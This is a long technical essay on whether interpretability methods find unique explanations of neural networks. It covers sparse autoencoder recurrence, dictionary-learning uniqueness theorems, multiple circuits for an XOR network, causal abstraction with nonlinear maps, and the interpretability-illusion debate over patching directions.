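The idea for the milder version came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of its training, it already captured 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. If all SAEs behaved this way, that would explain why different seeds give different latents. But more than half of the latents in the GPT-2 study reached similar directions from 96 different starting points, so at least those must have moved a long way.

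### What recurrence is evidence for

A latent can recur in every training run without being the kind of part that researchers want. In the coloured-shapes example, well-trained SAEs with nine latents and only one active at a time would all learn a latent for "blue square". This would happen because their shared training objective favours compounds, so training with more seeds would not reveal the mistake.

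A real feature can also fail to recur. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained SAEs of four designs with exactly 3,200 latents each. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Stable latents in GPT-2 fire more than twice as often as unstable ones, so reappearance may partly reflect how common a feature is. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare behaviour such as deception.

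Recurrence rules out the explanation that a latent exists only because of where training started. Together with the result from the random GPT-2, it is good evidence that the trained network's activations have a structure that this kind of SAE reliably picks out. Sometimes that structure is a direction, and sometimes it is only a space that several directions share, in which case it is safer to name the space as a part. Recurrence also makes a finding useful to other laboratories, because they can look for the same latent in their own dictionaries. To call the latent a part of the network's computation, researchers also need evidence that later layers use it as a unit, and not as two latents that the objective has merged.

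## Theorems on when a sparse decomposition is unique

Ghosh and colleagues assumed that a unique best dictionary exists when they proved that dictionaries converge as their training data grow. Researchers in dictionary learning, the older field on which SAEs draw, have proved that one exists under certain conditions. Their theorems are probably the best reason to think that a network could have one correct list of feature directions, but the argument can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold.

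### How sparsity narrows the choice

If the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can all be active at once in any amounts, positive or negative, the activations fill three-dimensional space, and any other three independent directions reconstruct them equally well. If at most two can be active at a time, the activations fill only three planes, one for each pair of directions. Another dictionary of three directions, also limited to two at a time, can cover only three planes, so its planes must be the same ones. Any two of these planes meet in a line along one of the original directions. The other dictionary therefore has the same directions, apart from order, sign and length.

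Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general version in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose that *m* directions generate the data, with at most *k* active at a time. Any dictionary of *m* directions that reconstructs the data exactly, also with at most *k* active at a time, must match the generating directions up to order and scale if two conditions hold.

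The spark condition requires that no two different combinations of *k* or fewer directions produce the same activation. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets this condition for *k* = 1, because no two of the five directions lie along the same line. It doesn't meet it for *k* = 2, because a feature's two neighbours, active together, can produce the same vector as that feature alone.

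The other condition is enough varied data. For six directions with two active at a time, there are 15 possible pairs, and 450 suitably chosen activations suffice. If the strengths are random, three activations for each pair are enough. But an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations, and no training set could include them all.

The proof gives a sufficient amount of data, but less may be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that many combinations can be missing. Roughly, the remaining combinations are enough if each direction belongs to the same number of them and those containing it have no other direction in common. The paper also allowed for noise and showed that small errors in the data cause proportionately small errors in the recovered directions.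 But its proof still needs a huge number of examples of each combination when the dictionary is large.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition is also NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known. It also reports a result from other recent work that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents and no reconstruction error would satisfy the condition without a separate check, but SAEs trained on language models always leave some error.

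### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues apply this mathematics to language models. They start from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the activation for an input *x* is exactly

$$f(x) = Az(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The *M* directions $a_i$ are the atoms, and $z_i(x)$ is the nonnegative strength of atom *i*. At most *K* atoms are active on any input. *M* can be much larger than the number of dimensions.

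Their version of the spark condition is the lower restricted isometry property. For every list of numbers $v$ with at most 2*K* entries different from zero,

$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. The difference between two descriptions that each use *K* atoms has at most 2*K* such entries. The property therefore means that two different descriptions always produce different activations, and that the activations differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much as the descriptions do. For the pentagon, the largest possible $\gamma$ is about 0.44 when *K* = 1 and zero when *K* = 2. The six directions that tiled the weekday circle also fail for *K* = 2, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

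They also require varied inputs. For every set of *K* atoms, there must be inputs on which only those atoms are active, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of those inputs. This is an idealisation, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many inputs, and when *K* is at least 2, finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

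Given these assumptions, Theorem 1 applies to any alternative dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly and has the lower restricted isometry property at its own sparsity. If the alternative has the same size and the same maximum number of active entries, it is the same dictionary apart from order. An alternative of any size needs at least *K* active entries for some activations, and one smaller than the original needs at least 2*K* for some activations.

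The last case can occur even in two dimensions. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal halfway between them, and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with just (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduces every activation, but it needs two atoms instead of one whenever the diagonal is active. Theorem 1 allows this smaller dictionary, so calling the three-atom dictionary the right one requires a further preference for using fewer atoms per activation over having fewer atoms in the dictionary.

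The proof begins like the example with three planes. The inputs that use a given set of *K* atoms fill a *K*-dimensional subspace, which the rival must cover with finitely many subspaces of its own. Finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one, so one of the rival's subspaces must contain all of it, and the rival therefore needs at least *K* active entries. When the rival is the same size, its subspaces match the original ones, and two subspaces that share a single atom meet along that atom's direction. For smaller rivals, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival's entries that build it. If the rival always used fewer than 2*K* entries, a counting argument would assign every atom a different entry, so the rival could not be smaller.

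For almost all choices of atoms, a second theorem gives a much higher minimum for the number of active entries a smaller dictionary needs. This minimum depends on the number of dimensions and on how many entries are missing. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer entries would need at least 309 active entries on some inputs to reproduce the same data exactly. SAEs typically use far fewer.

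### Back to the coloured shapes

The coloured shapes have six atoms, and each input activates two of them. Richness would require all 15 pairs to occur. But no input has two colours or two shapes, so six of the pairs never occur and Theorem 1 does not apply.

Uniqueness does fail in this example. Besides the nine combined entries, such as "blue square", there are rivals with six entries. Add half of the red direction to each colour, and subtract the same amount from each shape. A green circle is then

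$$(\text{green} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{red}) + (\text{circle} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{red}) = \text{green} + \text{circle}$$

and the extra red cancels for every other input as well. One could have added any other vector instead, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries.

This happens because every colour and every shape always has a strength of 1, not because some pairs are missing. If the strengths varied independently, an input might be 2 parts green and 1 part circle. The extra red would no longer cancel, and a single "green circle" entry would no longer have the right proportions. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem would then apply, because green occurs with circles, squares and triangles, and these three combinations share only green. With enough varied inputs, the separate colours and shapes would be the only dictionary of six entries that works with two active at a time.

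Language has many mutually exclusive features, such as the first letter of a word. By this reasoning, a lack of variation in strength might make these features ambiguous, but exclusivity alone need not. A word either starts with S or doesn't, so there may be little reason for a network to represent this at different strengths.

### Predictions for real dictionaries

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model would have, and a real SAE is probably too small to include them all. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. If an SAE has the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers the atoms that are most common in its training data.

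They explain why with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space, but a lone tree then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". As long as trees and sidewalks also occur separately, a word for each is better. The principle therefore assumes that no atom always accompanies another.

The guarantee is weak because it covers only atoms that are more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary combined. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms covered. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

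A related theorem covers hierarchies, where a narrow atom such as "dog" is active only when a broad one such as "pet" is. Even the atomic theory allows more than one decomposition here. For example, the activation 2 pet + 1 dog can also be written as 3 pet + 1 (dog − pet), which replaces the "dog" direction with a different one. Corresponding latents in the two descriptions are active on exactly the same inputs, so the theorem guarantees recovery of when each feature is active, but not of its direction. Someone who identifies features by their effects on later layers would count "dog" and "dog − pet" as different features.

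Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from these results and tested them on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and the open model Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of each model's vectors and matched latents by direction, using the usual similarity threshold of 0.7.

They first predicted that many latents in a small SAE would have matches in every larger one. This was true of 73% of latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents and 69% in the Nemotron one. In the larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

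They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, even when one SAE's data came from Wikipedia-based collections and the other's did not. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, usually about 1% of directions matched, and at most 15%. Similar data therefore don't automatically produce similar directions, but the SAEs could still agree for some reason other than atoms.

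The third prediction was that large enough SAEs would contain both broad and narrow features. The researchers tested this with word prefixes, places and species, and at every level of these hierarchies the best results came from SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, a broad feature disappeared and then returned as the SAEs got larger. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". In the SAE with 2,048, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words, because separate latents fired on those prefixes instead. In the largest SAE, the figures were back up to 95% and 98%.

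This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that larger dictionaries just keep splitting features, because the largest SAE could have 128 latents active at a time, while those with 512 and 2,048 latents could have only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared, so the return of the broad feature was partly an effect of loosening the limit. They suggest that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. They have not yet tested their theory on activations inside language models, where absorption persisted at every sparsity that Chanin and colleagues tried.

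### What the unmatched latents mean

More than a quarter of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had no match in at least one of the larger SAEs. To interpret this figure, it helps to know how many would have gone unmatched if only the random seed had changed. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for three of the Gemini SAEs:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
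|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At 32,768 latents, almost as many latents lack a match in a second training run as lack one in the larger SAEs. Most of the disagreement at that size could therefore come from variation between training runs rather than from the change in size. Size clearly matters at 512 latents, where 92% recur with a new seed but only 59% persist in every larger SAE.

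Under the atomic theory, the latents that don't persist are often "molecules", mixtures of atoms that a small dictionary has too few latents to represent separately. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. Other unmatched latents could be atoms too rare to be learned in every run.

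Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute. The theorems guarantee a minimum number of matches that depends on an unknown constant, so they don't predict whether 70% or 40% will match. The result also depends on the sparsity setting, and nobody knows which setting the theory requires. Allowing the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents to have 128 active at a time instead of 32 lowered the share that persisted from 73% to 59%.

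The matched latents may not be atoms either, since a shared objective could also preserve a compound like "blue square". Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they decompose smaller SAEs. This is reasonable for illustration, but they have no larger SAE in which to check whether those latents split.

This worry applies less to a comparison between the two models, although both SAEs had the same objective. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE, or about 8% of its dictionary, had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE that was active on much the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues speculate that different models may share a common set of atoms, but the models may also just reflect the same distinctions in human writing.

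### Whether an SAE would find the atoms

Even if a unique sparse dictionary exists, an SAE may not find it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple SAE with no offsets, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They proved that it recovers the true features when these are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, but it generally fails otherwise.

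In one of their examples, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the right directions but returns strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation. But a better encoder could at least have found those strengths. The example therefore combines a weak encoder with directions that Peng and colleagues' assumptions rule out when two or more features can be active at once.

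In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) adjust each latent's offset during training to control how often the latent is active. They proved that this procedure recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of features that follow their statistical model.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies three obstacles that keep ordinary SAEs from giving the same answer twice. Because latents can't be negative, dictionaries waste entries on pairs of opposite directions. Directions that are active together may be too similar to tell apart. The encoder may also be too simple to find the best sparse description, even when the dictionary is right.

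They also proved that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still describe the same activations differently. For example, a dictionary that contains both axes and both diagonals can describe the activation (3, 1) as 3 and 1 along the axes or as 2 and 1 along the diagonals. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents.

Their positive theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the activations of its latents. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input with low error. Latents that occur in any two typical descriptions must be close to independent, and they must occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. The combinations need not include every pair, so the coloured shapes qualify if their strengths vary. After the paper was accepted, the researchers wrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean and found that their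 original assumption about variation was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, under which the theorem holds.

They then added a remedy for each obstacle in turn. To measure agreement, they took the latents active in either of two runs on the same input and calculated what share was active in both:

| SAE | Agreement, synthetic data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
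| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on similar directions added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Stronger encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, built from 4,096 known directions, the three remedies together produced almost perfect agreement. On Pythia's activations, the SAE with the lowest error also had the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the main problem is that training gets stuck, and add that their dictionaries may be too small. They could be right, but the same results might also occur if Pythia's activations were not sparse sums of a fixed list of directions.

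### Why activations would be sparse sums

Peng and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, try to derive something similar from training. They consider a network that learns to classify inputs, where the inputs depend on hidden variables and the correct label probabilities depend on *n′* independent combinations of those variables. What the best possible network does depends on how *n′* compares with the number of dimensions, *m*, in its activations:

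| Conditions | What the best network represents |
|---|---|
| *m* is at least *n′* | The relevant combinations of variables, linearly but in an arbitrary mixture |
| *m* is less than *n′* | Generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
| *m* equals *n′* and the number of variables; activations are non-negative and as small as possible | One variable per neuron |
| *m* is at least *n′*; the variables are sparse and meet the spark condition | A linear mixture from which dictionary learning can recover each variable |

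The third row describes a network whose neurons are its true parts, and the fourth describes one that suits an SAE. Both rows also require assumptions about how the data arise. The third, for example, assumes that each label comes first and generates the variables according to a particular probability distribution.

It is unclear which row fits a language model. Such a model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the correct probabilities might depend on more combinations than the residual stream has dimensions. That would suggest the second row, where the linear representation hypothesis fails. But Zhou and Klindt's proof for that row assumes that all the variables can vary at once, so it does not cover strictly sparse variables.

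Every recovery theorem here assumes some form of sparse structure. Most assume that there are true atoms or variables to recover. Nelson and colleagues define success as agreement between runs, so they don't need true atoms or variables, but they do assume that both SAEs can reconstruct almost every activation from a few latents. None of the proofs shows that a trained language model meets these assumptions.

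Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of Theorem 1's conclusion could be treated as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If atoms would make the best dictionary unique, then failure to find a unique dictionary is evidence against atoms. The strength of this evidence depends on how well SAEs are trained, since poorly trained SAEs would fail to find a unique dictionary even if atoms existed. A dictionary whose error falls almost to zero while few latents are active would be more direct evidence for atoms. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' most accurate SAE used 40 latents at a time and still missed about 15% of an activation's squared length.

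## Many explanations of one small network

Even if someone found the one correct dictionary for a network, and so knew which directions it uses, they could still be unsure which algorithm it runs on them and where each step happens. Nobody can check every possible answer for a language model, but Méloux and colleagues did so for a network that only computes XOR, to find out whether the field's usual standards rule out all but one explanation.

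### Two routes to an explanation

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then work out what it computes, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task. Méloux and colleagues call this "where-then-what" and judge it by two criteria. Circuit error measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full network's, and is zero for a perfect circuit. Mapping consistency evaluates the interpretation of the circuit. For XOR, an interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron and truth values to its activations. It is consistent if each neuron's truth value always matches its gate's output for the values feeding into it.

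Take two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, and a network with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If $h_1$ counts as "true" at 1 or above, it computes OR. The other neuron computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If $h_1$ instead counts as "true" only at 2, both neurons compute AND. No gate could then produce the output from them, because both are false for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. The consistency criterion therefore rules out this interpretation.

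The other route, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and searches the network for places that could hold its variables. XOR has several candidate algorithms. In symbols, the two from earlier are

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B)$$

and

$$(A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B)$$

where ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not". The first has the intermediate variables "at least one" and "not both". The second has "A but not B" and "B but not A".

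To test a proposed location, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They replace the activations at that location with those from a second input, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the answers match for every swap, the algorithm is causally aligned with the network under that mapping.

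In the two-neuron network, let $h_1$ represent "at least one" and $h_2$ represent "not both", with 0 meaning true for $h_2$. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and we replace the value of $h_2$ with its value on (0, 1). In the algorithm, "not both" becomes true and the answer changes from false to true. In the network, $h_2$ drops from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 2, which is true if we count outputs above 0.5 as true. Every other swap also matches, so the IIA is 100%.

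The second formula fails on this network. Its variable "A but not B" is true for (1, 0) and false for (0, 1), but the hidden neurons have the same activations for both inputs, so the hidden layer cannot encode that variable. Causal alignment can therefore rule out one of two algorithms that compute the same function.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is larger than it needed to be. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep and which to delete, few enough for a computer to try them all.

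They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. The other method was stricter, but even with only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning mappings with an IIA of 100% and no unnecessary neurons.

Identifiability failed at each stage of both routes. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm was causally aligned with the network, and the same algorithm could be aligned with different parts of it. The problem persisted when the researchers made the network larger, trained it for different lengths of time, added noise or trained it on several Boolean functions at once. It also appeared when they extended the study to MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

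Larger networks have far more candidates. With four neurons in each hidden layer instead of three, there would be 28 connections and about 268 million ways to keep or delete them. Most of these would not compute XOR, but the number that do can easily grow too.

### How many of these are rivals?

The count of 45,500 probably overstates the disagreement, because many of these explanations may be compatible. For example, two perfect circuits don't conflict if one is just the other plus a connection that makes no difference.

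Even two circuits that share no neurons can each explain the same network. A second two-neuron network computes XOR by the other formula, with ReLU(A − B) for "A but not B", ReLU(B − A) for "B but not A", and their sum as the output. A larger network can contain both pairs of neurons, average their outputs, and count anything above 0.25 as true. Each pair on its own still gives the right answers, so each is a perfect circuit, although the two run different algorithms.

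Interchange interventions show that neither pair is the whole explanation. Suppose the input is (0, 1) and $h_1$ is replaced with its value from (0, 0). The first formula predicts that the answer becomes false, but the second pair still contributes 0.5, so the network's answer stays true. The network runs both algorithms and averages their outputs. Low circuit error alone would have suggested that the two algorithms were competing explanations rather than parts of the same one.

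The consistency criterion is also lenient. It doesn't specify whether a high activation means true or false, so one can relabel an OR neuron as NOR and adjust the next gate to compensate. This shouldn't count as a new explanation. But six hidden neurons allow at most 2⁶, or 64, such relabellings, and 535.8 divided by 64 is still more than eight, so relabelling can't explain all of the surplus.

The 159 minimal mappings are harder to dismiss, because they passed the causal test and contain no unnecessary neurons. Some may still be compatible with each other. If one layer computes a variable and the next layer copies it, swapping the variable in either place has the same effect, and both locations are correct. This explains how one algorithm can have several locations, but not the more serious result that two different algorithms can both pass the test.

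One could also object that the network is unrepresentative. Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR, and this network has six, so it has plenty of room for duplication. It also has only four input combinations to get right, so a circuit that gave random answers would match XOR one time in 16. Reproducing a language model's behaviour on thousands of prompts is a much harder test.

But a language model also has far more capacity than any single narrow task needs, even if it has too little for everything it does. The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are one example of duplication in a real model, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports language-model circuits that perform well while sharing little structure. The toy result is good evidence that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but the figure of 45,500 is a poor guide to how many explanations to expect elsewhere.

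### What makes equivalent circuits more common

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examined which conditions produce equivalent circuits by varying the architecture and training of small networks, also trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, including an L1 penalty, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so they are not a dependable way to give a network a single circuit, at least at this scale.

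Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks got simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. This supports the suspicion that the number of circuits can be a poor measure of disagreement, since a network with one pathway and many redundant circuits can have a clearer explanation than a network with two separate pathways and fewer circuits.

Stricter tests can also reduce the number of candidates. The essay *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats a whole circuit in an XOR network as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and swaps one or the other between a clean and a corrupted run. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, the two tests that focus on the circuit. The two tests that focus on the environment were more useful for choosing between circuits. Completeness tests whether the environment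 could recover the behaviour without the circuit, and independence tests whether changing the environment would disrupt the behaviour. One set of neurons had the highest score on both.

This settled which neurons to include but not which connections between them. Several circuits with the same neurons but different connections had equal scores. In some cases neither circuit contained the other, so useless extra connections can't explain all the ties. The essay suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here, and that researchers may have to look at the weights.

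Méloux and colleagues likewise propose stronger criteria, or several at once, but also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, an explanation that does so reliably may be good enough even if others work equally well. They think having several explanations becomes a problem when the purpose is understanding. Accepting several for prediction or control is sensible as long as they also agree on new inputs.

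### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is an accurate high-level description of a more detailed system. Roughly, there must be a map from the system's states to the algorithm's states such that intervening on the system and then mapping gives the same result as mapping first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

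*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction specifies where by dividing the network's variables into separate blocks and assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own block. In the two-neuron network, $h_1$ was the block for one variable and $h_2$ the block for the other.

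If the blocks must consist of neurons, this works only when neurons are suitable parts. Researchers who think networks store information along other directions first apply an alignment map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes as a learned, reversible function that exposes variables hidden in the activations. They use the map to convert the activations to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, convert back, and run the rest of the network.

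The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. Training then adjusts the map, which is a rotation in the standard version, until swaps in the network produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The map has to be reversible so that every set of new coordinates corresponds to an activation the network can continue from, but the definition doesn't require it to be a rotation.

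### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right outputs for a task is causally aligned with every network that solves it. The assumptions are as follows:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. Pieces of text are.
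- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that an unrestricted map can carry out the whole algorithm itself. Since different inputs have different activations, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute the value of each variable in the algorithm, and put those values in the coordinates reserved for them. After someone swaps a value, the return map computes the algorithm's new answer and outputs an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. Because there are only countably many inputs, they leave plenty of activations available for the swaps.

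The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron XOR network because the network violates the second assumption. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, so no map, however complicated, could recover "A but not B" from them. Transformers probably satisfy this assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding, and cite evidence that trained models come close. The third assumption is less certain, and they acknowledge that some networks violate it.

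The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In their first task, the network received four short vectors and had to decide whether "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" were both true or both false. One candidate algorithm checks each equality and then compares the results. With rotations and similar linear maps, the match with this algorithm was much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer holds the two equalities separately. With a powerful nonlinear map, the match was close to perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

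The second task was IOI, with models from the Pythia family. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But even before training, the nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with every model, including the two smaller ones that never learned the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

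A randomly initialised model has no algorithm for IOI, so an IIA of 100% can't be evidence that it runs this one. Most of that accuracy must come from the map, which is itself a neural network trained to produce the right answers.

The trained maps did not always work. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem applies to it too. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map having too little capacity. In IOI, the map generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data, so it had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

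### Which maps to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Without a restriction, the result resembles an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object counts as running almost any program if we can match its states to the program's however we like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats which class of maps to allow as the important question.

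Allowing the map too little freedom is also unhelpful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, under a map that changes nothing. This interpretation is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. A useful map has to simplify the network without adding a computation the network doesn't perform.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. They have a reasonable motive, since later weights act linearly on activations and can use a variable that lies along a direction without further processing. Linear maps also distinguished trained from untrained models better. As the Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned IOI, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map's IIA was near perfect from the start.

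Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat this as support for linear representations, but say they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

A linear restriction could also exclude real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. When it appeared, in August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers in the field search mostly with linear maps, so most of the representations they find will be linear. In neuroscience, some researchers have the opposite complaint, that arbitrary linear maps between brains and models are already too permissive.

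Researchers met this problem earlier with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property itself. Proposed remedies included testing how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled, and recommend deciding case by case.

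Three checks still seem worth requiring of any map. It should fail on a random network, work on new cases such as unfamiliar names, and be much simpler than the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. The nonlinear maps for IOI clearly do not pass the first two checks. Passing all three would be good evidence that the variable belongs to the network and not to the map, but several maps could still pass.

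### The dispute over patching directions

Researchers had already debated whether linear maps can create the variables they seem to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a single direction can change a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrated this with a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first activation has no effect on the output, and they call it disconnected. The second would have an effect but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries the number. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

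| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third activation only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The second patch works because the first activation differs between the two runs and the second activation can change the output. Neither activation does both when the network runs normally, but a direction that combines them does. Judged by the output alone, the combined direction is as good a location for $x$ as the third activation.

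To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that later weights ignore and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to the third activation and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore appeared to reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

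That figure holds only if the remaining part of the direction is left shorter than length one. The supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 when treated the same way. If both are rescaled to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both give 5. Under either convention, the test doesn't single out the third activation in this network.

Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here. Rotating the hidden layer can make the combined direction play the role of the third activation and turn the other two directions into a disconnected and dormant pair. The hidden layer has no special coordinates, so this is the same indeterminacy as in the residual stream. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix components that the architecture keeps apart, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

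Their main evidence came from GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find one direction that carries the position of the names in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream just after it. For each patch, they measured how often the answer flipped to the wrong name and how much the model's preference for the right name fell, where 100% means that the preference disappears on average.

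| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
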